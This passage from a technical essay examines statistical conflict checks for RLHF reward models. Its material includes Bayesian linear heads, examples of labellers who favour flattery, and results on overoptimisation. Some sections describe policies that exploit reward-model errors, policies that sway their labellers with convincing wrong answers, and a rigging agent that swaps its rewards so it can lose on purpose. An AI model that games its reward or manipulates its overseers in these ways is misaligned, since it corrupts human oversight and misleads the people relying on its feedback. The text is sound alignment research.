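Some signals come with a loss function but no probability model. *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) defines the cut for such cases and discusses how to scale the losses of different modules relative to each other and to the prior. A team could use this to compute the cut posterior but not the tail probability, because a loss alone doesn't determine what data to expect.

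### The check on a linear reward head

The easiest reward model to check is a linear one on top of a frozen language model. The language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y), a fixed list of numbers, and the reward is φᵀe(x, y). *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, describes a Bayesian version of this model that can supply p(φ | z).

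It starts from a normal prior for φ with mean zero and precision α in every direction. The exact posterior has no simple form, so the method uses a Laplace approximation: it finds the posterior's peak, φ̂_z, and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature there. Write dᵢ for the difference between the two embeddings in comparison i, and pᵢ for the fitted probability that the first response wins. The covariance Σ_z is then the inverse of

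H_z = αI + ∑ᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ.

Each comparison adds information only along the direction in which its two responses differ. It adds the most when the model assigns both responses an equal probability of being preferred.

The check then follows the five steps from the previous section, with the update and the simulation adapted to comparisons. For the update, the analyst uses the normal distribution fitted to z as the prior for φ, adds the prior for η, and fits a second Laplace approximation to their joint posterior given the later labels. The analyst inverts the joint curvature matrix for φ and η before taking the block for φ, because inverting only the φ block would treat the bias as known exactly and make the updated posterior too narrow. The closed-form formula then gives T.

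For each simulation, the analyst keeps every prompt and pair of responses fixed, as a regression does with its inputs, and draws only a new label for each pair. The policy that produced the responses was trained against a reward model fitted to z, so once z is known, only the labels add information about what people prefer. Drawing new responses would add variation that has no bearing on whether the observed labels are surprising given these responses. The argument fails if someone's opinion of a response affects whether it receives a label, as when users rate only the answers they love. The likelihood must then include that selection.

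The procedure never has to estimate φ from w alone, which is useful because a batch of a few hundred labels could not determine thousands of weights. Yu and colleagues list the lack of need for a non-informative prior as a practical advantage of their check.

Leaving out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), a shortcut from the reward-model literature, would damage the check. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting them because recomputing them all takes a lot of computation when labels arrive one at a time. The factors are never larger than ¼, so omitting them overstates the information in each comparison at least fourfold. Where the data outweigh the prior, the posterior's standard deviations are then at most half their proper size. *RewardUQ* multiplies its uncertainty estimates by an adjustable constant, which can correct a uniform error of this kind, but the check has no such constant. In a one-parameter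 model with equally informative sources and a posterior half as wide as it should be, a nominal 5% threshold would raise false alarms about 12% of the time.

### A weight on flattery

Suppose one entry of the embedding is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 otherwise, and φ is its weight. The original data include 400 comparisons between answers that differ only in flattery, and people chose the flattering answer in half of them. Each comparison contributes ¼ to the precision, so p(φ | z) is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/100.

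The later labels point somewhere else. Taken alone they put the weight at 1.5, also with a precision of 100, which means that these labellers chose the flattering answer about 82% of the time. The team's model has no bias parameter, so it treats both sets of labels as measurements of the same weight. Their precisions are equal, which puts the updated mean halfway between them, at 0.75, with a precision of 200. Then

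T = ½ { log(200/100) + 100/200 − 1 + 100 × 0.75² } ≈ 28.2.

If both sources measured the same weight, the later estimate would fall around 0 with a variance of 1/100 + 1/100, or a standard deviation of 0.141. The observed 1.5 is 10.6 standard deviations from 0. Under the model, T averages about 0.35, and the probability of a value of 28.2 or more is roughly 3 in 10²⁶.

The shift would also matter in practice. With a weight of 0.75, the reward model predicts that people prefer flattery 68% of the time. Fully optimising a policy against it with β = 0.1 would raise the odds of a flattering answer over an otherwise identical plain one by a factor of about 1,800.

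This arithmetic treats the later labels as a single normal measurement. About 670 comparisons would give such a measurement, and applying the Laplace approximation directly to them gives a mean of 0.82 and a T of about 34. These figures are higher because each comparison provides more information near even odds than at 82%, but the verdict is the same.

Adding a bias parameter η to the later labels can reverse the check's result. The later labels then measure φ + η, so the result depends on what the team believed about η beforehand.

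| Prior for the bias η | Updated mean of φ | T | Tail probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias allowed | 0.75 | 28.2 | 3 in 10²⁶ |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 6 in a million |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.14 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

With the wide prior in the third row, the check raises no alarm and φ barely changes, because the model attributes 1.47 of the later estimate to bias. A team with evidence that its users reward flattery could use the prior in the last row, which is centered on a substantial bias but limits how far that bias may vary. This prior is as wide as the one in the second row, but it removes the alarm.

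In the last two rows, the team can still train on the later batch. The bias term absorbs the labellers' preference for flattery, while the same labels help train the reward model's other weights. The team leaves the bias term out when the reward model scores responses for the policy. But the reward model can now learn almost nothing about flattery from the later labels. Even if people really had come to prefer flattery, φ would stay close to zero, because nothing in w distinguishes a changed preference from a biased label.

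All of this also depends on the 400 original comparisons that cover flattery, because the same later labels would be much less surprising if there were only a few.

### One shift among thousands of weights

A real embedding has thousands of entries, and T adds up the movement in all of them. Suppose there are 4,096 independent weights, and the later labels are as informative as the original ones about each. With no conflict, T would average 1,420 with a standard deviation of 22.6. The flattery shift adds about 28. If the other weights move as much as expected, the tail probability is 0.11, so the check does not flag a shift of 10.6 standard deviations in the flattery weight.

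Movement in parameters can also suggest a change in preferences where there is none, because different parameters can produce the same preferences. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) identified which changes to a reward function are undetectable from various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. Their results for comparisons depend on the noise in people's choices. If people always pick the option with the higher reward, the data reveal only the order of the options, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, how often they pick the lower-reward option reveals the size of each gap, and much less ambiguity remains. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

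Neural networks also add ambiguities, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, doubling the first matrix and halving the second leaves every output unchanged. Comparing the weights before and after retraining could therefore show a large change even when every reward stayed the same. The linear head avoids this problem because its posterior has only one peak.

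A statistic built on rewards deals with both difficulties. Before looking at w, the team chooses m reference pairs of responses, each pair answering one prompt. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the differences between their embeddings, so that Dφ lists the reward gaps. If φ has a normal posterior, so do the gaps, and the new statistic is the divergence between their distributions after and before the later labels:

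T_D = KL(N(Dφ̂_y, DΣ_yDᵀ) ‖ N(Dφ̂_z, DΣ_zDᵀ)),

where φ̂_y and Σ_y are the mean and covariance of φ after both sources. The closed-form formula and the simulations work as before, with m in place of the number of parameters. No row of D may be a combination of the others, or the covariance matrix has no inverse. Each prompt's arbitrary zero level cancels in every gap, and T_D can never exceed T.

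In the 4,096-weight example, a single reference pair that differs only in flattery again gives a T_D of 28.2 and a tail probability of 3 in 10²⁶. The two answers have to match closely in other features, because if they also differed by one unit in each of 99 others, the flattery shift would be only 1.06 standard deviations of the gap's expected movement.

*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) defines a user's preferences with contrasts of this kind. It fixes a context and two actions that differ in a single behaviour, such as a concise and a detailed reply with the same memory and tool settings, and computes a normal posterior for the difference in their scores. A team could write similar pairs for every bias it worries about and add some ordinary pairs from the original data and the policy's outputs. Computing a separate T_D for each pair would show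 which judgements had changed, but would also create more chances for a false alarm.

A team could also put the distribution on the preference probability itself. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that reads example comparisons in its input and returns a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, for whether one response beats another. The divergence between two Beta distributions also has a closed form, so a team could measure how much the model's output changes when the later labels are added to the examples. However, the width of these distributions is a doubtful measure of what the model knows. Hong and colleagues prove that the training loss on a single pair is smallest when the concentration of the Beta distribution takes a value that depends only on the prior, the number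 of examples and the weight of a penalty, not on how well the training data cover that pair.

### Beyond the linear head

A linear head can reweight existing features but can't learn new ones, so the check can raise an alarm even when every label is honest. Suppose people like longer answers up to a point and dislike them beyond it, and the embedding records length as a single number. The original comparisons are between short answers and give length a positive weight. An optimised policy writes much longer answers, and careful labels on those give length a negative weight. The two sources conflict because the reward model is too simple to fit both. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated the responses, even with unlimited data.

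A more flexible reward model needs a posterior over more of the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) obtained one with Laplace-LoRA in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, written as the product of two thin matrices. Laplace-LoRA trains the reward model this way, then fits a Laplace approximation over the correction weights.

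Yang and colleagues get from weights to rewards by treating the reward as a linear function of the weights near their fitted values. The gradient of the reward with respect to the weights then replaces the embedding used for a linear head. The steps of the check are otherwise the same, provided that the later labels don't move the weights so far that the linear approximation becomes inaccurate.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the resulting uncertainty helps against overoptimisation. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, which stood in for human preferences. They then sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a separate language model and picked the highest-scoring of n responses. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score of the chosen responses eventually fell as n increased. Subtracting a penalty for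 uncertainty, which grew with n, gave considerably better gold scores. This is encouraging for a conflict check, which needs a posterior that is wide where the original data are sparse. But they used the posterior only to adjust scores and never updated it on new labels.

Memory is the main constraint. A linear head on a 4,096-number embedding has a covariance matrix with about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. A rank-8 correction to a single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 trainable weights, and their covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries, or about 17 gigabytes at standard precision. A large model has many such matrices, so Laplace-LoRA approximates each layer's curvature as a product of two much smaller matrices. This complicates the check, because adding the curvatures from w and z gives a sum of two such products, which usually can't be written as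 one product. A statistic on a few dozen reward gaps would at least keep the final divergence calculation small.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared Laplace-LoRA with other Bayesian methods on question-answering tasks. Laplace-LoRA's results varied across datasets, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of the alternatives. It did poorly in an experiment that began with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time, and the researchers suspect that so little data gave a bad estimate of the curvature. On one task, the advantage of Bayesian methods over ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. On a standard calibration test, rescaling the model's confidence by a single number did about as well as the Bayesian methods. A team that only wants well-calibrated predictions could use rescaling alone, but the check needs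 a distribution over φ or over reward gaps, which rescaling doesn't provide.

Another option is to update the posterior after each preference label. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a method that keeps a normal posterior over a small set of directions in the network's parameter space and updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. In simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat four common alternatives on calibration and on how much it learned from each label, and it ran much faster.

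The filter would suit the check well, since its state after the last original comparison is p(φ | z), and feeding in the later labels gives the full posterior. The filter can let the parameters drift between comparisons, but any drift makes a later shift look less surprising, so the check should run with drift turned off. Zhou and Biyik usually find their small set of directions from an early round of training. If that round uses only original data, the set may omit the direction in which the later labels would move the parameters, and the check would then miss the conflict.

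*RewardUQ* provides the most direct evidence on the quality of these posteriors for language reward models. It trained four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model on three preference datasets and scored them on a standard benchmark, using a measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, though a group of small neural heads beat it on one dataset. The base model mattered more than the method. The linear head did much better on embeddings from a model already fine-tuned as a reward model than on those from a general language model. All four methods were reasonably well calibrated in the two models examined most closely, with predicted preference probabilities within ten percentage points of the observed frequencies on average.

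Those results favour starting with a linear head on embeddings from an existing reward model, but they don't establish that the posterior is good enough for a conflict check. *RewardUQ* tested intervals for individual rewards and preference probabilities, whereas T depends on the whole covariance matrix. The paper also did not evaluate any of the models in a reinforcement learning loop.

A team can test part of the check on its own data before collecting any later labels. It splits the original comparisons at random, treats one half as z and the other as w, sets the bias to zero and runs the check. Both halves come from the same people judging the same kinds of response, so they should not conflict. Over many random splits, a 5% threshold should therefore raise an alarm about 5% of the time. If alarms are much more common, the posterior is too narrow or the likelihood is wrong. The team can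 then change some labels in the second half to favour flattering answers, and measure how many changes it takes to trigger an alarm.

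## Where the analogy fails in theory

Statisticians developed the conflict check for datasets that stay fixed during the analysis. In RLHF, the policy generates the responses that receive the later labels, may influence the people who label them, and is then trained against the resulting reward model. Some of the problems below also affect ordinary cut models, while others arise only because there is a policy. The numerical examples are again calculations on simplified models.

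### Cutting the wrong source

As the reversed biased-sample example showed, an alarm doesn't show which source is at fault. The original comparisons could be worse than the later labels, even though a team may be inclined to blame the later ones because the policy helped to produce them. Suppose the weight w in the previous section's flattery example instead describes whether an answer cites a source that supports it. The original labellers worked quickly, never opened the links and chose the cited answer half the time. The later labellers had time to check and chose it 82% of the time. The statistic is again 28.2 and the tail probability about 3 in 10²⁶, but cutting w now means that the reward model doesn't reward supporting citations, which people value.

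A small number of fresh, trusted labels can settle the question. Suppose careful labellers compare 40 new pairs that differ only in the citation. They will choose the cited answer about 20 times if the true weight is 0, and about 33 times if it is 1.5. Accepting the later labels when the count is 27 or more gives the wrong result about 2% of the time if the weight is 0 and 1% of the time if it is 1.5. Forty pairs are enough, even though the disputed batches contain hundreds of comparisons each, because the new labels are only used to choose between two values. A count close to 27 would suggest that neither batch is right.

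The model may also be wrong even when both batches are sound. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) presents a check that targets a particular assumption. The analyst adds a parameter that has a default value in the original model and relaxes the assumption at other values. The statistic measures how fast the model's fit would change if the parameter moved away from its default, and simulations show how large a rate of change to expect.

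Yang, Nott and Presanis applied the check to a model of influenza severity in the UK in the winter of 2009–10. For intensive-care admissions among people aged 65 and over, two ways of combining the results gave conflict probabilities of 0.034 and 0.058, where small values indicate conflict. The conflict might have come from the intensive-care data, the hospital data, the priors or the way the model grouped ages. They suggest estimating the extra parameter to see whether the added flexibility accommodates the conflict. For a reward model, the natural candidates are the spread of the bias prior, the amount of noise in the labels and any features the reward formula lacks.

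### Large shifts that raise no alarm

In the original flattery example, 400 comparisons between matched answers gave the weight a precision of 100. Suppose there had been only four comparisons, evenly split, which gives a precision of about 1. The later labels still put the weight at 1.5 with a precision of 100. In the normal model that Yu and colleagues use, the updated mean is the precision-weighted average of the two estimates, which is 150/101, or 1.49.

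The shift is almost twice as large as before, but it is now unremarkable under the model. The predicted distribution of the later estimate is centered on 0 with a variance of 1 + 1/100, so 1.5 is only 1.49 standard deviations away. T is 2.9, compared with an average of 2.3 in simulated data.

| Original comparisons about flattery | Precision from z | Updated weight | Tail probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
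| 4 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.47 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.36 | 6 in a million |
| 400 | 100 | 0.75 | 3 in 10²⁶ |

The first row has the largest contamination and the only tail probability above 0.05. If the team fully optimises a policy against the reward model in that row with β = 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of about 2.8 million, compared with 1,800 in the last row. The normal approximation is rough with four comparisons, but a better approximation would not make up for the missing evidence.

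*Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* describes the same limitation in medical data. When one side of a comparison rests only on a diffuse prior, the uncertainty hides any conflict. In the paper's study of HIV among men who have sex with men in Poland, one source could not conflict with the others because they did not determine the quantity it measured.

This is a serious weakness for reward models, because optimisation tends to move the policy towards responses the original data cover poorly. A team should therefore report the smallest shift the check could have detected. With 400 original comparisons, the check raises an alarm at the 5% level once later labellers choose flattery about 57% of the time, but with only four comparisons they would have to choose it about 88% of the time.

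The table also suggests a fix that needs few labels. In this example, eight comparisons are enough to raise an alarm, and forty leave no doubt. A team can write matched pairs for the biases it worries about and have trusted people label them before optimisation begins. It can't foresee every bias, so it also needs some trusted labels on the kinds of response that the policy turns out to favour.

### Errors in both sources

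If the labellers in both batches share a weakness, the two sources agree and the check passes. Suppose careful people are indifferent to flattery, but the labellers in both batches favour it, and each batch implies a weight of 1 with a precision of 100. The updated mean is 1 and the precision rises to 200, so the later batch only makes the team more confident in the error. T is 0.097, the lowest value possible with these precisions, and the tail probability is 1. Cutting w would not help, because the estimate from z is wrong by the same amount.

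*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) analyses one source of such errors. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts concludes that the shopper likes paying more for less. The robot is wrong about the choice set, the options the shopper was choosing from. Freedman and colleagues point out that this mistake is easy to detect when a person picks something the robot thought impossible. In the peanut example, however, the purchase looks like ordinary evidence, and more purchases by the same shopper would reinforce the error.

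They also simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at a goal and therefore demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so it learned a very inaccurate reward. Such mistakes were usually harmless in their randomised tests, where the median loss was zero for every type of misspecification. Losses were largest when the person could not choose the best option and the robot's list of options only partly overlapped with the person's.

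A labeller who can't spot the factual errors in a long answer is like the shopper. The labeller compares how the answers appear, but the reward model treats the choice as a judgement of the answers themselves. If the original and later labellers both miss the errors, comparing their labels will not reveal the problem.

Whether a conflict check detects a conflict can depend on how the data are divided. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* analysed 24 trials of smoking-cessation programmes and found a 94.7% probability of no conflict under one split and 23.4% under another. A check may detect conflicting evidence only when it lies on opposite sides of the split. The second split did not prove that anything was wrong, because the apparent conflict was mild and involved small trials with implausibly large effects.

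Splitting preference data by date puts hurried labellers in both groups. Splitting by time spent, expertise or access to reference material could separate them from careful ones. If every labeller makes the same mistake, the team needs another kind of evidence, which it can get by checking claims against documents or running the code in an answer. Training several reward models on the same labels doesn't replace this evidence, because the models' errors can be correlated.

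### Honest labels and a reward model that is too simple

A reward model with a single weight for length can trigger an alarm even when every label is honest. Let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose people's utility is x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 2. The original answers' lengths are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, and the optimised policy's between x = 3 and x = 4. The reward model is a straight line in x.

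The slope of this curve at x is 1 − x/2. For these lengths, the least-squares line has the same slope as the curve at the middle of the range, which is 0.75 for the original answers and −0.75 for the later ones. The difference is 1.5, the same as between the two flattery weights. If each slope has a precision of 100, T is again 28.2 and the tail probability is about 3 in 10²⁶. The statistic alone can't distinguish this case from biased labels.

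Stopping the updates would be a mistake here. With a slope of 0.75, the reward model favours ever longer answers, although utility falls to 0 at x = 4 and to −3 at x = 6. Replacing the old data with the new would make the model favour empty answers, whose utility is also 0. Because the two batches cover ranges symmetric around the peak, pooling them gives a slope of zero, and the model would treat every length as equally good. Adding an x² term solves the problem because one curve then fits both batches.

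There is almost no sign of this in the original data. Between 0 and 1, the best straight line stays within 0.042 of the curve, and using it changes the predicted preference between two answers by at most about 1.6 percentage points. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range, and that the effects of differences in inputs can become almost impossible to diagnose when there are many inputs and researchers report only summaries of each one. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proves that the slope of a least-squares line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear.

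So before cutting, a team should test whether a richer reward model removes the conflict. The method of Yang, Nott and Presanis suits this, with the coefficient of x² as the extra parameter and zero as its default. But the two batches don't overlap in length, so a flexible enough model could also fit labels from people who were biased about long answers. If the later labellers judged some of the original short answers and agreed with the original labels, a general bias would be less likely, but they might still be biased about long answers only. Trusted labels on long answers would test for that directly.

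The formula for people's choices can also be too simple. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, for continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in that formula can produce a very large error in the inferred reward parameters. Their proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

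They also proved a more reassuring result. Let θ* be the parameters inferred with the correct model of the person and θ̃ those inferred with the assumed one. If the logarithm of each model's choice probabilities curves downwards in the parameters with strength at least c, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions.

Under this condition, a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter bound on the reward error. In simulated tasks and a test with human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. But the guarantee is weakest where the data are uninformative, because c is small there.

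### A policy that influences its labellers

The labels discussed so far describe people's views, though imperfectly. A policy may also change what people say, for instance by making a wrong answer more convincing, and the next section covers evidence that this happens. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalises the problem for an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. In the paper, the learning process is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions based on the full history of the agent's actions and observations.

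A reward-learning process is unriggable if the expected reward function at the end is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history only provides evidence about which environment the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent can influence some unriggable processes.

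In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier, and a child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10, compared with 1 for a child who wants to be a doctor. The classification depends on what the parents would say.

| Parents' answers | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same, with banker and doctor equally likely | Yes | Yes |
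| Independent, with banker and doctor equally likely | Yes | No |
| Mother always says banker, father always says doctor | No | No |

In the first case, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled, but in the last, the child chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. It would choose the mother even if it lost 1 point by asking her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better under either reward function by itself.

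In the middle case, each answer has a one-half chance whichever parent the child asks, so the choice of parent doesn't change the expected reward function. But when the parents disagree, the result depends on which one the child asked. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why this can matter. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and the agent is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gains when its own side loses. The chance that the final reward favours white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

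A conflict check can miss violations of both properties. Suppose a team has no original evidence about the right career, gives each of the two options a probability of one half, and assumes that a parent's answer reveals the truth. Either answer then makes one career certain, so T is always log 2, or 0.69. Every simulated value of T is the same, so the tail probability is 1 and the check passes in all three cases, including the one where the child chooses its own reward.

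The check can also report a conflict when nobody has influenced the answer. If the original evidence made "doctor" 99% likely and both parents sincerely said "banker", T would be log 100, or about 4.6, with a tail probability of 0.01. The check compares the new answer with earlier beliefs, but rigging and influence depend on what the answer would have been if the policy had acted differently.

Repeated questions can provide some of the missing information. In an unriggable process, the expected value of the next estimate equals the current one, so the estimate should not drift in a predictable direction. If a policy puts 20 unrelated questions of this kind to labellers, the probability of always getting the easier-to-satisfy answer by chance is about one in a million. This test would not detect the middle case, where the answers still divide evenly. To detect that, the team has to ask both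 parents, which in RLHF means running an experiment, such as randomly assigning the same pair of responses to people who have or have not talked to the policy about it.

Armstrong and colleagues propose giving the agent the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, a repair that works for any learning process. They tested this in a small grid world where the agent could ask a mother or a father. The parents' answers were independent, and the mother's was correct by definition. The ordinary agent learned to ask the father because he was closer. It expected a reward of 5.2, but its true average was 2.45. An agent whose reward always depended on what the mother would say got 5.0.

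The cut posterior can be seen as a simple version of this repair. The team collected z before optimising the policy, so nothing the policy does can change p(φ | z). This resembles one of Armstrong and colleagues' illustrations, an instruction to maximise a reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. But the reward model then learns nothing more. A less drastic option is to keep updating it, but only on labels for a fixed reference policy's responses, from people who have not used the optimised policy. Those labels are much harder for the optimised policy to influence, but they may not cover the responses it now produces. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

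### Repeated checks and moving baselines

A team that retrains its reward model every week will probably also run the check every week. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Checks that share original data are positively correlated, which would typically lower the figure, but it would still be well above 5%.

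The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of checks, so each of 20 planned checks uses 0.0025. If the team doesn't know how many checks it will run, it can use 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for the kth check, because these thresholds never add up to more than 0.05. The first threshold is 0.025 and the twentieth is 0.00012, so later checks detect only large conflicts.

Testing many reward gaps in each round adds to the problem. Thirty reference pairs over 20 rounds make 600 tests, about 30 of which would give false alarms at the 5% level. When *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* corrected for multiple tests in the Polish HIV study, allowing for their correlations, one of six tail probabilities rose from 0.008 to 0.175. Correcting for six tests doesn't by itself explain an increase that large. The correction relies on a normal approximation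 that was imperfect, so the paper treats the adjusted figures as exploratory.

A sequential test lets the team check the results as often as it likes. Suppose labellers compare matched flattering and plain answers, and the team wants to detect a rise in the share of flattering choices from 50% to 60%. The team starts with a score of 1. After each choice, it multiplies the score by the probability of that choice if the share is 60%, divided by its probability if the share is 50%. This ratio is 1.2 for a flattering choice and 0.8 for a plain one.

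If the true share is 50%, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5% by Jean Ville's 1939 inequality. If the true share is 60%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 150 comparisons. In a full conflict check, the model's prediction from z and all earlier labels would replace the 50%. The team also has to specify in advance which bias it is looking for, and the test will be slow to detect a very different one.

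Conflict checks can also miss gradual change. Suppose the labellers' weight on flattery rises by 0.1 each round, and each batch estimates it with a precision of 100. A team that compares each new batch only with the previous one expects a difference of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.141, if the weight hasn't changed. A difference of 0.1 has a tail probability of 0.48, so a typical check finds nothing unusual. After 15 rounds, the weight has still risen by 1.5, as much as in the original flattery example.

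Against a fixed baseline, the drift would typically trigger an alarm in the third round. A team that pools all its earlier batches would typically get one in the fourth, because the old data slow the change in the average. Both results assume an uncorrected 5% threshold and estimates equal to their expected values. The team misses the drift if it discards old data or gives them so little weight that the baseline moves with the labels.

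A fixed baseline can become outdated because people's preferences change, and it may contain nothing about the policy's newer kinds of response. The team can periodically collect new trusted labels, chosen independently of the policy's reward scores, and compare those with the baseline too. If the new labels differ from the baseline as much as the later signal does, preferences have probably changed. If only the later signal differs, the team has more reason to suspect bias.

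### A frozen reward model and a policy in training

In a drug study, an error in the estimated concentration doesn't grow after the researchers cut feedback. But in RLHF, the policy can keep training against the frozen reward model, which makes the damage from the reward model's errors worse.

This happens even if the reward model is right on average. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A response chosen at random has an expected error of 0, but the one with the highest score has an expected error of 2.5. With 10,000 responses, the highest-scoring one has an expected error of 3.9, even though the reward model hasn't changed. The policy's drift away from the original data adds to the problem, and the next section examines that drift experimentally.

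Small errors can also have large effects. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that the best policy can jump as the reward changes when several responses are tied or nearly tied. Suppose a flattering answer and a plain one would score the same under the correct reward, but the frozen reward model gives the flattering one an extra 0.01. A policy that only maximises the score will always flatter. A tiny, unsurprising movement in φ can therefore completely change the policy's behaviour, and neither T nor its tail probability would indicate this.

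Xu proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for choosing responses more randomly, restores continuity, so that small changes in reward produce small changes in the policy. The KL penalty in RLHF works similarly, because it is an entropy bonus plus a term that favours responses the reference policy already gives. If the reference policy splits evenly between the two answers, a reward error of 0.01 with β = 0.1 raises the share of flattery only to 52.5%. With β = 0.001, the same error multiplies the odds of flattery by about 22,000.

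The penalty reduces the effect of an error without correcting it. A team that stops updating the reward model should therefore stop optimising the policy too, or at least keep β high and limit how far the policy can move from its current behaviour. The team can use the pause to collect trusted labels on the current policy's responses, which would also help determine whether z or w was wrong.

However, stopping at the alarm may be too late. The later labels describe a policy that has already trained against the reward model, perhaps for a long time. If that policy is exploiting an error in φ, freezing both models preserves the behaviour. To remove it, the team has to return to an earlier version of the policy.

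## Experiments on freezing and updating reward models

A team can mistakenly freeze the reward model when a new batch of labels is sound (a wrong cut), or train it on labels that the policy has corrupted (a missed cut). Researchers have measured the harm from wrong cuts fairly directly, in simulations where a larger model provides the labels. Evidence on missed cuts is more scattered. Some experiments found that people's judgements get worse as a policy gets better at winning their approval, and others measured what bad rewards do to a policy. None of the experiments below retrained a reward model on people's corrupted judgements and measured the damage.

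### Gold models and the cost of freezing

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration that a frozen reward model fails under enough optimisation. Gao et al. trained small reward models on labels from a large "gold" reward model, then optimised policies against the small models. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but the size of the policy did not change the shape of the curve.

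This design favours updating because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, however far the policy moves. Unlike human labels, they can't be degraded by fatigue or persuasion.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) extended the design from one round of training to four. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

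Stopping after the first round means using none of the later labels. The gold score of the policy from that round collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200 nats (the unit for divergence calculated with natural logarithms), and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model and trained against an updated reward model kept positive gold scores even at large divergences.

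Training the reward model on all the batches together worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A fixed-size sample from all the batches did slightly better than the newest batch alone. The full set did best partly because it was larger, with four times as many comparisons as the first batch by the fourth round. But the newest batch was no larger than the first, and a reward model trained on it alone still prevented the collapse, because the batch covered the responses of an optimised policy.

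In the terms of the two-module model, pooling z and w beat using w alone, and both beat the cut.

The gains shrank after three rounds, and every configuration still had some overoptimisation after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the reward model's and gold model's scores, after rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which rose again in every round once the policy had moved far enough, and rose fastest in the first. A team working with real people couldn't compute this measure, since it requires the gold model's scores. It also doesn't depend on which response got which score. If the scores were spread symmetrically around their mean, a reward model that exactly reversed the gold model's ranking would have a discrepancy of zero.

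Besides pooling the data, Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from successive rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. This loosely resembles a partial cut, because it limits how much any single batch can change the reward. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging did no better than using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

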